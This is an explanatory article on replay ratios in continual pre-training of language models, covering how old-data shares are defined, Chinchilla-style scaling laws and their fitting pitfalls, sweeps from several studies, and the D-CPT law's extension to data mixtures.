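# Replay ratios in continual pre-training, and whether scaling laws can predict them

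## What is a replay ratio, and what would make one right?

A replay ratio is the share of old text, meaning text of the kind a language model has already seen, in the data used to train that model further. This further training, called continual pre-training, teaches a finished model a new field, a new language or more recent events without building another model from scratch. With too little old text, the model loses older abilities, and with too much it learns little that is new. Developers have mostly chosen the ratio by rule of thumb or by trying several values. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed formulas meant to predict the right ratio from small experiments.

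### Loss and forgetting

Pre-training is the first stage in making a language model. The developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds them to the model, which at every position gives a probability for each token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), gives the usual formula, which averages the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token and flips the sign. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it one tenth has a loss of 2.30. A lower loss is better, but no model reaches zero because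 nobody can predict text perfectly.

Validation loss is the same quantity on text that the developer kept out of training, so it measures how well the model handles a kind of text rather than how well it has memorised particular passages. Work on continual pre-training tracks both general loss, measured on held-out old data, and domain loss, measured on held-out new data. Researchers often prefer these to benchmark scores because loss changes smoothly even in small models. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, used validation loss for their 150-million-parameter models because accuracy on downstream tasks was no better than chance at that size.

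Developers usually retrain from random starting values on the old and new data together, which soon becomes expensive if they do it for every update (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024, *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*). Continuing from an existing model on the new data alone is cheaper, but it can cause forgetting, which is a rise in the general loss. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, trained models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and then continued on a more specialised collection called Knowledge-Pile. The domain loss fell, while the general loss tended to rise.

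Each training step computes a gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to lower the loss on the current batch of text. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains forgetting in terms of these gradients. A step on one piece of text lowers the loss on another if their gradients point broadly the same way, and raises it if they point in opposing directions. When the batch holds only new text, the update doesn't account for increases in the loss on old text, and these accumulate over many steps. Replay puts old text back into the batch, so the update accounts for its loss too.

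*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a transformer with two million parameters on addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition of three-digit numbers, one task after another. Under ordinary training, the model's accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. When the training data also included replayed examples that the model itself had generated, the forgetting disappeared. The tasks are toys, though, and the argument behind the experiment assumes that the model has enough capacity to learn new tasks while retaining old ones.

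### Which way the ratio runs

The replay ratio is the share of continual pre-training tokens that come from old data. At 20%, one token in five is old. Papers differ on whether they report the old share or the new one. Ibrahim and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Kotha and Liang all report the old share. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, report the new share and call it the mixture ratio. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, define a symbol for each share but state their recommended mixes as shares of new text. The symbol α also varies in meaning. It is the old share in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment* and the weight on new facts in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026).

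| Source | Its own measure | Counts | Example | As a replay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | "x% replay" | old text | 5% | 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | replay ratio | old text | 0.1 FineWeb, 0.9 Knowledge-Pile | 10% |
| *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* | α | old text | 0.25 | 25% |
| Gu and colleagues | R | new text | 1/4 | 75% |
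| Que and colleagues | r_d | new text | 0.924 | 7.6% |
| *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* | α | new text | 0.9 | 10% |

Gu and colleagues' R = 1/4 is easy to mistake for a replay ratio, and someone who does so will train on three times as much new text as they did.

"Old data" rarely means the same documents the model was trained on. Gu and colleagues set aside 20 billion tokens of their general corpus before pre-training and used those for the continued run, so the replayed text was new to the model but came from the old distribution. People who download someone else's model often have no access to its training data. Kotha and Liang, working with Llama 3.1, replayed a public collection called SlimPajama as a substitute for the data that Meta never released.

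The ratio also doesn't determine which old text to use. According to *When to Review* (2026), most replay methods choose an amount and then sample uniformly or on a fixed schedule. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition*, two replay strategies with the same ratio and a similar number of old tokens led to different amounts of forgetting, and the one that led to less forgetting covered a wider range of facts. Thede and Chen (2026) add in *Replay on Demand* that forgetting varies between capabilities and changes during training. A single fixed ratio is therefore a simplification, though almost everybody uses one.

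### A fixed total or a longer run

Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of new text and wants 20% replay. There are two ways to do the sum.

Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of new text and chooses a replay ratio of 20%. If the whole run is limited to 10 billion tokens, it will contain 8 billion new tokens and 2 billion old ones, and 2 billion new tokens will go unused. If the developer uses all the new text, it must make up 80% of the run, so the total is 10 / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5 billion tokens, of which 2.5 billion are old. The longer run takes a quarter more compute.

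Keeping all the new text at a replay ratio of ρ multiplies the length of the run by 1/(1 − ρ). At 5% replay the run grows by about 5%, which hardly matters. At 50% it doubles, so *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment* counts 50% replay as twice the compute per step. Ibrahim and colleagues' "compute-equivalent replay" instead holds the total fixed and cuts new tokens to make room. In their controlled experiments, Kotha and Liang make room for replay by shortening the original pre-training, which is possible only when training the model from the start. When they adapt a finished 8-billion-parameter model, they accept the longer run.

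The meaning of a result depends on the budget convention. With a fixed total, every replayed token displaces a new one, so replay is worthwhile only if it helps more than the new text it displaces. With a growing run, nothing is displaced, and comparing 0% with 50% replay means comparing one run with another twice as long. A recommended ratio is therefore incomplete without its budget convention.

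### The Chinchilla law

Finding a good ratio by trial takes a full training run for each candidate. A scaling law offers a way around this: train many small models, fit a formula to their losses, and read off the loss of a run that nobody has paid for yet. Most attempts to predict the replay ratio borrow from one such formula, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 models. Its name comes from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they trained to test their conclusions. The law is

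L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (This α is an exponent and has nothing to do with mixtures.) The other letters are constants that come out of the fitting.

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's finite size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the added loss from training for a finite time on a finite sample, and it shrinks as D grows. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a re-analysis from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356, or about 2.53. Doubling the tokens cuts the last term to 0.276 and the loss to about 2.45. Doubling them again lowers it by only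 another 0.06.

The derivation assumes that the model sees each token once, so it gives no guidance on a small domain corpus that the developer trains on several times. D also includes all tokens, whatever their source, so it doesn't separate replayed tokens from domain tokens. The laws that Que et al. and Gu et al. built for continual pre-training add the mixture as a variable.

### Fitting a law, and leaving the range of the data

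Each training run supplies one or more data points: a model size, a token count and the loss that resulted. Fitting means searching for the constants that bring the formula's predictions closest to the observed losses, and "closest" needs a definition. Hoffmann and colleagues take the difference z between the logarithms of the predicted and observed loss, which for small errors is roughly the percentage error, and feed it into the Huber loss:

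- ½z², if z is no larger in size than a threshold δ;
- δ(|z| − δ/2), if it is larger.

With δ = 0.001, the penalty grows with the square of the error up to about 0.1% and linearly beyond that. A run that is 1% off therefore counts 19 times as much as a run that is 0.1% off, compared with 100 times under a plain squared error. This keeps a few outlying runs from dominating the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues report that larger values of δ made the fit follow the small runs too closely and predict the large ones badly.

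The other common measure is R², the share of the variation in the observed losses that the formula accounts for. A value of 1 is a perfect fit. Que and colleagues fitted the plain Chinchilla form to continual pre-training runs that mixed code and general text one to one, and got an R² of 0.9925 on the domain loss, against 0.8888 for an older scaling law from OpenAI. A high R² is weak evidence that a law can pick a replay ratio, because most of the variation in such a data set comes from differences in model size and training length. A law can capture those effects almost perfectly and still misplace the shallow minimum in loss between, say, 10% and 25% replay.

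The fitting can also go wrong. The search starts from a grid of initial guesses (4,500 of them in the Chinchilla procedure) and keeps the best result. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the search behind the published Chinchilla constants had stopped too early, because the code averaged the Huber losses instead of summing them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also added about 13% to the data term at 100 billion tokens. The faulty fit implied that the best use of compute was about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and the one their other two methods support. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that the 20-to-1 rule holds despite discrepancies of up to 15.2% in the reported model sizes. The rule is therefore more reliable than the individual constants.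 Que and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own law, where different starting guesses could lead to very different fits.

A scaling law is safest to use for interpolation, which means predicting runs within the range of those used to fit it. Predicting runs outside that range is extrapolation. The Chinchilla data reach about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so a forecast for 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens is interpolation, while a forecast for Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, is extrapolation.

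The Chinchilla law can be much less accurate on runs larger than those it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the law to one set of runs and tested it on larger ones, with up to 1,024 times the compute. The average Huber loss was 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ on the fitted runs and 9.0 to 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ on the larger ones, which correspond to typical errors of somewhat under 1% and 9 to 10%. The paper argues for a rival formula, but it used the combination of data and fitting method that suited the Chinchilla law best, so the comparison is not biased against the law.

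Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that a good fit does little to guarantee accurate extrapolation. On synthetic data, they found two sets of constants whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the training range, their predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real collections of runs, predictions from fits at least as good as the standard procedure's differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from poor searching, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum, but some would remain even with a perfect search.

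Scaling laws are a little more reliable for choosing a replay ratio than these figures suggest. A ratio cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a law fitted on runs at several ratios interpolates along that axis even when it extrapolates in model size or run length. A choice between two ratios also depends only on the difference between their predicted losses, so an error that affects both equally cancels out, but one that grows with the share of new text biases the comparison.

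### Three meanings of "right"

Even a perfect scaling law would only predict the general loss and domain loss at each replay ratio. Choosing a ratio from those losses still requires a criterion, and the literature contains three.

One way to choose a replay ratio is to set a limit on forgetting. The developer decides how far the general loss may rise, then picks the mix with the lowest domain loss within that limit. More new text normally lowers the domain loss, so this is normally the smallest replay ratio that stays within the limit. Que and colleagues express the allowed rise as a percentage of the starting general loss, while Gu and colleagues express it as an absolute amount, ε. In one case, Que and colleagues used a model with 1.8 billion parameters, a fixed total of 10 billion tokens, chemistry as the new domain and an allowed rise of 3%. Their law gave a new-data share of 0.924, which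 is a replay ratio of 7.6%.

Another is to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the objective of one family of data-mixing methods, with a weight for each domain. Ibrahim and colleagues use a plain average, which weights the losses equally, as a yardstick. Equal weights aren't fully neutral, because they count the same absolute drop in either loss equally, even when it is a much larger share of one than the other. General loss in the chemistry example started at 2.86, while domain loss in Que and colleagues' music experiments was around 0.73, so a drop of 0.1 is 3.5% of the first and 14% of the second.

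The limit and the weighted sum are closely related. Gu and colleagues write their objective as the domain loss plus λ times any rise in general loss beyond the tolerance. For a fixed λ, minimising this is the same as minimising a weighted sum. Setting a tolerance therefore implies a weight on forgetting, even if the developer never calculates it.

The remaining objective applies when new text is scarce, and it ignores general loss. The developer uses all the new tokens and adds as much old text as helps to minimize domain loss. Kotha and Liang found that old text did help, even though replay moves the training mix away from the target. Que and colleagues applied this objective to 5 billion tokens of music data, and their law gave a new-data share of 0.732, which means a replay ratio of 26.8% and a run of about 6.8 billion tokens. That replay ratio is more than three times the one in the chemistry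 case, but the domain changed along with the objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either one.

Invented figures can isolate it. Take a model with a general loss of 2.50 and a developer with 10 billion tokens of new text:

| Replay ratio | General loss, 10B total | Domain loss, 10B total | Sum of the two | Domain loss, all 10B new tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.70 | 1.700 | 4.400 | 1.700 |
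| 10% | 2.60 | 1.710 | 4.310 | 1.694 |
| 20% | 2.55 | 1.725 | 4.275 | 1.697 |
| 30% | 2.53 | 1.740 | 4.270 | 1.703 |
| 50% | 2.51 | 1.800 | 4.310 | 1.722 |

For the same model and text, the best replay ratio depends on the criterion. A 3% tolerance allows a general loss of up to 2.575, and the lowest domain loss within that limit is at 20% replay. The equally weighted sum of the general and domain losses is lowest at 30%. For a developer who cares only about the domain and uses every new token, 10% is best. Counting the domain loss twice in the sum lowers the best ratio from 30% to 20%, and relaxing the tolerance from 3% to 5% lowers it from 20% to 10%.

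## How much old data has worked in practice?

Real sweeps of the replay ratio look much like the invented figures above. As the share of old text increases, general loss drops steeply over the first few per cent and then levels off, while domain loss rises slowly. Researchers who ran such sweeps have mostly chosen ratios between 5% and 25%. Some developers of released models have gone higher, to 30% and even 60%.

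### From no replay to a few per cent

An early large study, *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Thérien and colleagues, 2023), replayed no old text. It took a 410-million-parameter model pre-trained on the Pile, a public English collection, and continued training it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources. The researchers suspected that replay would take too much compute if a model were updated many times, so they instead varied the peak learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A higher peak gave a lower loss on SlimPajama but a higher loss on the Pile. This was their only way to balance performance on old and new data, and the loss on the Pile still tended to rise.

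Ibrahim and colleagues, largely the same group, then added replay. They trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, reaching a loss of 2.17 on that dataset. They continued training on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or 200 billion tokens of German web text, keeping the total number of tokens fixed when they mixed in old data.

| Replay ratio | Pile loss after SlimPajama run | SlimPajama loss | Pile loss after German run | German loss |
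|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not run | not run | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retraining from scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

With 1% replay, 2 billion of the 200 billion tokens in the German run are old, and the Pile loss rises by 0.66, compared with 1.39 without replay. With 10% replay, the Pile loss rises by 0.29, and the German loss is only 0.02 higher than without replay. Beyond that, adding more old data helps the Pile loss less and hurts the German loss more. Going from 25% to 50% replay lowers the Pile loss by 0.09 and raises the German loss by 0.06.

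The average of the two losses is lowest at 50% replay in both settings. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% for SlimPajama and 25% for German instead, because the averages there were close to the best and a lower ratio lets the model see more new text. The two most carefully chosen ratios in this early literature therefore depend on a judgement about where the curve is flat enough. A strict limit on forgetting would have ruled out 25% for German. If the general loss may rise by at most 3%, to about 2.235, 5% replay stays within the limit for SlimPajama, but no ratio in the German sweep does, since even 50% ends at 2.24.

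They also trained a model of about 10 billion parameters, but only on SlimPajama with 0% and 5% replay. The Pile loss rose by 0.23 without replay and by 0.04 with 5% replay, while the SlimPajama loss was 2.00 in both cases. So 5% replay works at that size, but it is unknown whether 1% would have done nearly as well.

Their advice to others was to run short trials at several ratios, because the differences between ratios show up very early in training.

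Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) used 100% replay as the baseline in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, where they kept training a 15-billion-parameter model on only its original pre-training set. Their recipe for the data mixture and learning rate schedule beat this baseline by 9% in average accuracy. Because the recipe changed the data and the schedule together, the gain can't be attributed to the mixture alone.

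### Experience replay, step by step

Ibrahim and colleagues replayed the Pile in the order in which the model had first seen it. Experience replay, an older and more general method, draws at random from a store of past examples. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* is a test of it on four models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters. Each model learned English, then French, then German, from 100 billion tokens of each. With a batch of 4,096 examples and a replay ratio of 25%, the procedure runs as follows:

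1. Start with an empty store, called the buffer.
2. Collect 3,072 new examples from the incoming text.
3. Draw 1,024 examples at random from the buffer and join them to the new ones.
4. Compute the gradient on the whole batch and update the parameters once.
5. Put the new examples in the buffer and go back to step 2.

Drawing every batch from one buffer of old and new data would be simpler, but each new example would get less training as the buffer grew, because the chance of drawing any particular example is one divided by the buffer's size. Fixing the share of replayed data avoids this and also fixes the compute per new token. Since the run keeps all its new tokens, 25% replay takes 1.33 times as much compute per new token as training without replay. The buffer sits on disk, where space is cheap, and a background process loads examples early so that the processors don't have to wait.

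The share of old data may have been lower than the nominal replay ratio, because the published pseudocode also adds examples from the current language to the replay buffer. If the actual runs did this, half the buffer was French by the end of the French stage, and at a nominal 25% replay only 12.5% of the training mix was English.

The researchers combined replay with a second technique, gradient alignment, which tries to make the gradients from different batches point the same way. Every 500 batches, the program compares the current parameters θ with the parameters θ′ from 500 batches earlier and resets them to

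θ′ + 0.1 × (θ − θ′)

so the model keeps a tenth of the distance it has travelled. This looks like throwing away most of the training. But earlier mathematical work on the method, called Reptile, showed that it approximately minimises the loss on those batches minus a term that grows when their gradients agree. Because the batches contain both old and new text, the training then favours updates that help both. The extra compute is negligible.

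Several of the paper's averages don't match the rows they summarise, so the table below uses the losses for individual languages. Each cell gives the losses without gradient alignment at 0%, 25% and 50% replay, in that order.

| Model | English loss after the English stage | English loss at the end | Rise in English loss | German loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99M | 3.60 / 3.20 / 3.00 | 4.70 / 4.03 / 3.60 | 1.10 / 0.83 / 0.60 | 2.60 / 2.27 / 2.36 |
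| 560M | 3.30 / 2.90 / 2.55 | 4.20 / 3.53 / 3.12 | 0.90 / 0.63 / 0.57 | 2.40 / 1.91 / 2.34 |
| 1B | 3.00 / 2.50 / 2.30 | 3.70 / 2.78 / 2.50 | 0.70 / 0.28 / 0.20 | 2.00 / 2.22 / 2.33 |
| 6B | 1.90 / 1.20 / 1.10 | 2.00 / 1.30 / 1.17 | 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.07 | 1.10 / 0.90 / 0.80 |

At every model size, the final English loss is lower with more replay. But the models with replay already had much lower English loss before any French arrived, when the buffer can only have held English. At 6 billion parameters, the gap was 0.70 both then and at the end. Some extra training on English text should help a little, but a gap that size is hard to explain, and it has nothing to do with protecting old abilities from new ones.

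The rise in English loss after the English stage is a fairer measure of forgetting. By that measure, 25% replay helped a lot at 1 billion parameters but not at all at 6 billion, where the model forgot very little anyway. Its effect on German was erratic, lowering the loss at three sizes and raising it at 1 billion.

Replay looks more effective when measured by benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the 6-billion-parameter model scored 55.3% without replay, 66.7% with 25% replay and 66.9% with 50%. A model trained on all three languages together scored 67.8%. Adding gradient alignment to 25% replay lowered the final English loss further at every model size, by 0.05 for the smallest model and 0.19 for the largest.

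The researchers conclude that using a third more compute for 25% replay is better than using it to train a bigger model, but that increasing replay to 50% is worse than training a bigger model. This conclusion rests on curves fitted to four model sizes, and on a first-stage advantage that the replay runs shouldn't have had. It also leaves out every ratio between 0% and 25%, where Ibrahim and colleagues found most of the benefit.

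### Why a small share goes a long way

The most striking result for a low ratio comes from *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, which uses 120,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a subject and an employer. The study pre-trained small models on biographies of 100,000 of them, then continued training on biographies of the other 20,000. Because the people are invented, a model can learn about them only from the biographies, and the two sets of facts can't overlap.

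With a 500-million-parameter model of the Qwen2.5 design and 10% replay (a new-data share of 0.9), they measured how often the model got the first token of an answer right:

| What the model replayed | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.2% | 95.4% |
| One real biography of every old person | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| Two real biographies of half the old people | 82.8% | 95.6% |
| Text the model generated, using the existing method LAMOL | 62.6% | 95.4% |
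| Text the model generated, using the paper's own method | 64.7% | 95.5% |

The model had scored about 95% on the old facts before the new training began, so replaying a little data about every person preserved almost all of that accuracy. Raising the replay ratio to 33% added less than a percentage point.

The row for half the people is the most informative. Even if the model answered every question about the replayed people correctly, its 82.8% overall accuracy means it also got about 66% right for people it never saw again, compared with 25% without replay. Replay evidently protects facts that are not in the replayed text.

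Text that the model generates itself is a much weaker substitute for replaying real old data. In a 160-million-parameter model, 10% real old text was enough, but 10% generated text raised accuracy on old facts only from 9% without replay to between 11% and 22% under ordinary training, depending on the method.

The paper also offers a theory of why this happens, for a single-layer transformer. In this simplified model, each token has a score for every answer it might support, and attention adds up the scores of the tokens in the prompt. Training pulls each score towards a value that depends on how often the token and the answer occur together in the current training text. The initial score affects how long this takes but not the final value. So if the current text contains only new facts, the model eventually loses the old associations, however strong they were.

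Replay moves the end point. Write ρ for the replay ratio. For a given token, the answers the model converges on are then

ρ × (average over old answers) + (1 − ρ) × (average over new answers)

and the old answers stay in the sum for any ρ above zero. The analysis also implies that replay makes the scores fluctuate more around their end point, which the researchers think strengthens the model's hold on old facts. Methods that penalise changes to important parameters only slow the drift. In the Qwen experiments, old-fact accuracy under such a penalty ended at 13% to 23%, lower than with no protection at all.

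Taken literally, though, the formula gives old answers 10% of the weight at 10% replay, far from 94% accuracy. The gap probably arises because the formula applies token by token. Old and new people can share a first name such as "Sam", so old and new answers compete for it. A surname that occurs only among the old people has no new answers attached, so the old answers have no competition there even when there is little replay.

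The same point can be made without any language model. Take one parameter x. The old text has a loss of 20x², which is lowest at x = 0, and the new text has a loss of (1 − x)², which is lowest at x = 1. The old text is 20 times as sensitive to x as the new. Minimising the mixture gives

x = (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + 20ρ)

With no replay, x goes to 1 and the old loss climbs to 20. With 5% replay, the old loss is 4.7. With 10%, it is 1.9, and the new loss rises by only 0.48. If the old text is instead no more sensitive than the new, with a loss of x², 10% replay prevents only 19% of the increase in old loss. A small share of replay is enough when the old text depends heavily on parameters the new text hardly needs, but not when both are equally sensitive to the same parameters.

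A real model has billions of parameters with a wide range of sensitivities. That would produce roughly the curve in the German sweep, where the first 1% of replay gives large gains and further replay gives smaller gains up to 50%. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly.

### Changing the ratio and the length of the run together

Most sweeps fix the number of tokens and vary the ratio. Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025), in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, varied both. They trained SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to solve bAbI tasks, which are short puzzles such as "John grabbed the apple. John moved to the bathroom. Where is the apple?" They tried totals of 10 million, 32 million, 100 million, 316 million and 1 billion tokens, each with 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% replay. The training details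 make clear that these percentages are the share of old text, although one passage in the paper defines them as the share of task data.

They scored each run by adding the accuracy on bAbI to the average change on eight general benchmarks. Replay of 5% to 10% was enough to keep the general scores, and more than 10% brought no meaningful gain. With longer runs, accuracy on bAbI stopped improving at 316 million tokens and slipped a little at 1 billion. The preferred ratio was the same across the range of lengths, so a short trial might be enough to find it. But 5% was the smallest ratio tested, so less might have been enough. bAbI puzzles are also very narrow, which may make them easier to learn than a new language.

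The study's appendix shows why a replay ratio can mislead when quoted on its own. The study originally included a ninth general benchmark, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and performance on it collapsed. One problem asks how many of 40 screws are left after putting together four tables with four legs each and two screws per leg. The original model correctly answered 8. After training with 40% replay, the model didn't multiply by the two screws per leg and answered 24.

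Keeping GSM8K performance took more than 80% replay because the replay text, a web collection called DCLM-Edu, has far less maths than the mixture SmolLM2 was originally trained on. When Spiegelhalter and colleagues made 15% of the replay text maths problems, GSM8K performance no longer dropped, even with total replay of only 5% to 25%. Maths text then made up 0.75% to 3.75% of the whole run. The added problems were variations on GSM8K's own, so some of the recovery came from new training rather than retained ability. Still, changing the content of the replay text cut the replay needed from over 80% to as little as 5%.

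This matters most for people who adapt someone else's model and have to guess what data it was trained on. Even if they choose a sensible replay ratio, the model can lose an ability that their substitute text doesn't cover.

### Ratios in released models

Ibrahim and colleagues describe two larger projects that used a similar combination of replay and learning rate schedule. DeepSeek-AI made a code model by continuing to train its general model, DeepSeek-V2, on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. The 1.8 trillion old tokens were several times the total that the 10-billion-parameter model in Ibrahim and colleagues' own experiments was trained on. The new model wrote much better code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language. Glorioso and colleagues used 60% replay in a final phase of 50 billion high-quality tokens, and their model, which combines a transformer with another architecture,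 improved without catastrophic forgetting.

Ibrahim and colleagues mention no sweep behind either figure, so both are best read as ratios that worked. That is much weaker evidence than if they had outperformed nearby ratios, because the flat curves in the controlled sweeps suggest that a wide range would have worked too.

### Where the 5–15% figure comes from

In their survey, Chen and colleagues give the rule of thumb that mixing in 5–15% old data consistently preserves general abilities, though the best ratio depends on the task and the model. They cite six papers for this. Four are about adapting models to other languages, including one on Japanese and two on Chinese. The other two are the scaling-law papers by Que and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues, which cover specialised domains. Most of the base models are versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, with up to 70 billion parameters.

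The survey gives no ratio for any of the six individually, so a reader can't check how it arrived at its 5–15% range. Examples in the two scaling-law papers include replay ratios of 26.8% and 75%, both above that range. The range fairly describes common practice in adapting mid-sized and large models to a new language or field, but it is not a measured optimum.

The controlled studies cover rather different ground:

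| Source | Model | New text | Tokens in the run | Ratio preferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 405M | English web and books | 300B | 5% | sweep from 0% to 50% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 405M | German | 200B | 25% | sweep from 0% to 50% |
| *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* | 99M–6B | French, then German | 100B new per language | 25% | 0%, 25% and 50% only |
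| Spiegelhalter and colleagues | 1.7B | bAbI puzzles | 10M–1B | 5–10% | sweep from 5% to 25% |

The clearest reason to replay more old data is that the new text differs more from the old. When Ibrahim and colleagues switched the new text from English to German, with the same model and method, forgetting without replay rose from 0.27 to 1.39, and the replay ratio they chose rose from 5% to 25%.

That seems to contradict the survey, since most of its six papers are also about new languages. Model size may account for some of the difference, because small models forget more. Without replay in the English, French and German experiments, English loss rose by 1.10 in the smallest model and by 0.10 in the largest. A 70-billion-parameter model could plausibly learn Chinese on 10% replay when the 405-million-parameter model in the German sweep needs 25%. This is a guess, since no study here ran the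 same language sweep at both sizes.

The effect of run length is harder to judge. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that longer runs did not need more replay over a hundredfold range of lengths, but their longest run was 1 billion tokens. DeepSeek-AI's run was 6,000 times as long, and its 30% replay may reflect that length, the difference between code and prose, or caution about a very expensive run.

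## How can the Chinchilla formula be extended to include the mixture?

The Chinchilla law doesn't distinguish old tokens from new ones, so a formula that predicts the replay ratio has to add the mixture as a variable. Most attempts to do this concern models trained from scratch on several kinds of text. Of the six fitted formulas that Liu and colleagues survey, only the D-CPT (domain-specific continual pre-training) law by Que and colleagues is for continuing an existing model.

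### The formula, term by term

The D-CPT law is

L = E + A/N^α + B·r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the continued run. The new variable, r, is the share of that run that comes from the same corpus as the validation text, so it is the replay ratio in the formula for general loss and the new-data share in the formula for domain loss. A run with 20% replay has r = 0.2 in the general-loss formula and r = 0.8 in the domain-loss formula. Que and colleagues fit the two formulas separately for every new domain, with nine constants in each formula.

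E and A/N^α have the same meaning as in the Chinchilla law. The term B·r^η/D^β is the part of the loss that further training removes. Its size also sets how fast the loss falls as the run gets longer, so it increases with the amount of relevant text. A run with hardly any relevant text has little to gain from continuing.

The last term, C/(r + ε)^γ, is a penalty for diluting the relevant text. It drops steeply over the first few per cent of r and then levels off, as general loss does in real sweeps. It doesn't contain D, so more training doesn't reduce it. According to the formula, a run with 50% replay therefore levels off at a higher general loss than a run on old text alone.

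Without ε, the penalty would be C/r^γ, so the predicted general loss would go to infinity as r goes to zero. The real loss is high but finite. In a chemistry run of 10 billion tokens without replay, the general loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter model rose from 2.86 to 3.47. Adding ε, usually fitted at about 0.1, caps the penalty at C/ε^γ. The value of ε also controls how much the first few per cent of replay help.

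Invented constants show how the terms combine. Let E + A/N^α be 1.85, with B = 0.05, η = 1.5, β = 0.3, C = 0.8, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and D in billions of tokens. The predicted general losses are:

| Replay ratio | After 1B tokens | After 10B tokens | Gain from the longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.118 | 3.118 | none |
| 5% | 3.020 | 3.019 | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 2.955 | 2.955 | 0.0008 |
| 20% | 2.872 | 2.870 | 0.002 |
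| 50% | 2.754 | 2.745 | 0.009 |
| 100% | 2.685 | 2.660 | 0.025 |

At low replay ratios, the predicted loss depends almost entirely on the ratio, not on the length of the run. This is because the fitting procedure forces η above 1, so the gain at 5% replay is always less than a twentieth of the gain at 100%.

Model size and replay ratio also never appear in the same term. Cutting replay from 20% to 10% therefore raises predicted general loss by the same amount for a model with 0.5 billion parameters as for one with 4 billion. If the developer minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, or minimises the domain loss while using all the scarce new text, the formula gives the same ratio for every model size. Model size matters only when the developer limits the rise in general loss, because that limit depends on the model's starting loss.

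That is a strong assumption, since small models seem to forget more than large ones. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, also give a theoretical reason to doubt it. They argue that a model can hold a limited number of skills, and that the mixture determines how it divides this capacity among the specialised skills of different domains. A larger model can hold more skills from each domain, so the penalty for dilution should shrink with size. Their theory is about training from scratch, but finite capacity limits a continued model too.

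### Four requirements

Que and colleagues arrived at this form by listing what a formula should do and looking for one that does it. They set four requirements:

- Adaptability: the formula gives a finite, sensible loss for every r from 0 to 1.
- Explicit trends: the loss falls as N, D or r increases.
- Implicit trends: each extra token lowers the loss by more when r is larger. In calculus terms, ∂²L/∂D∂r is negative.
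- Consistency: at a fixed r, the formula turns into the Chinchilla law.

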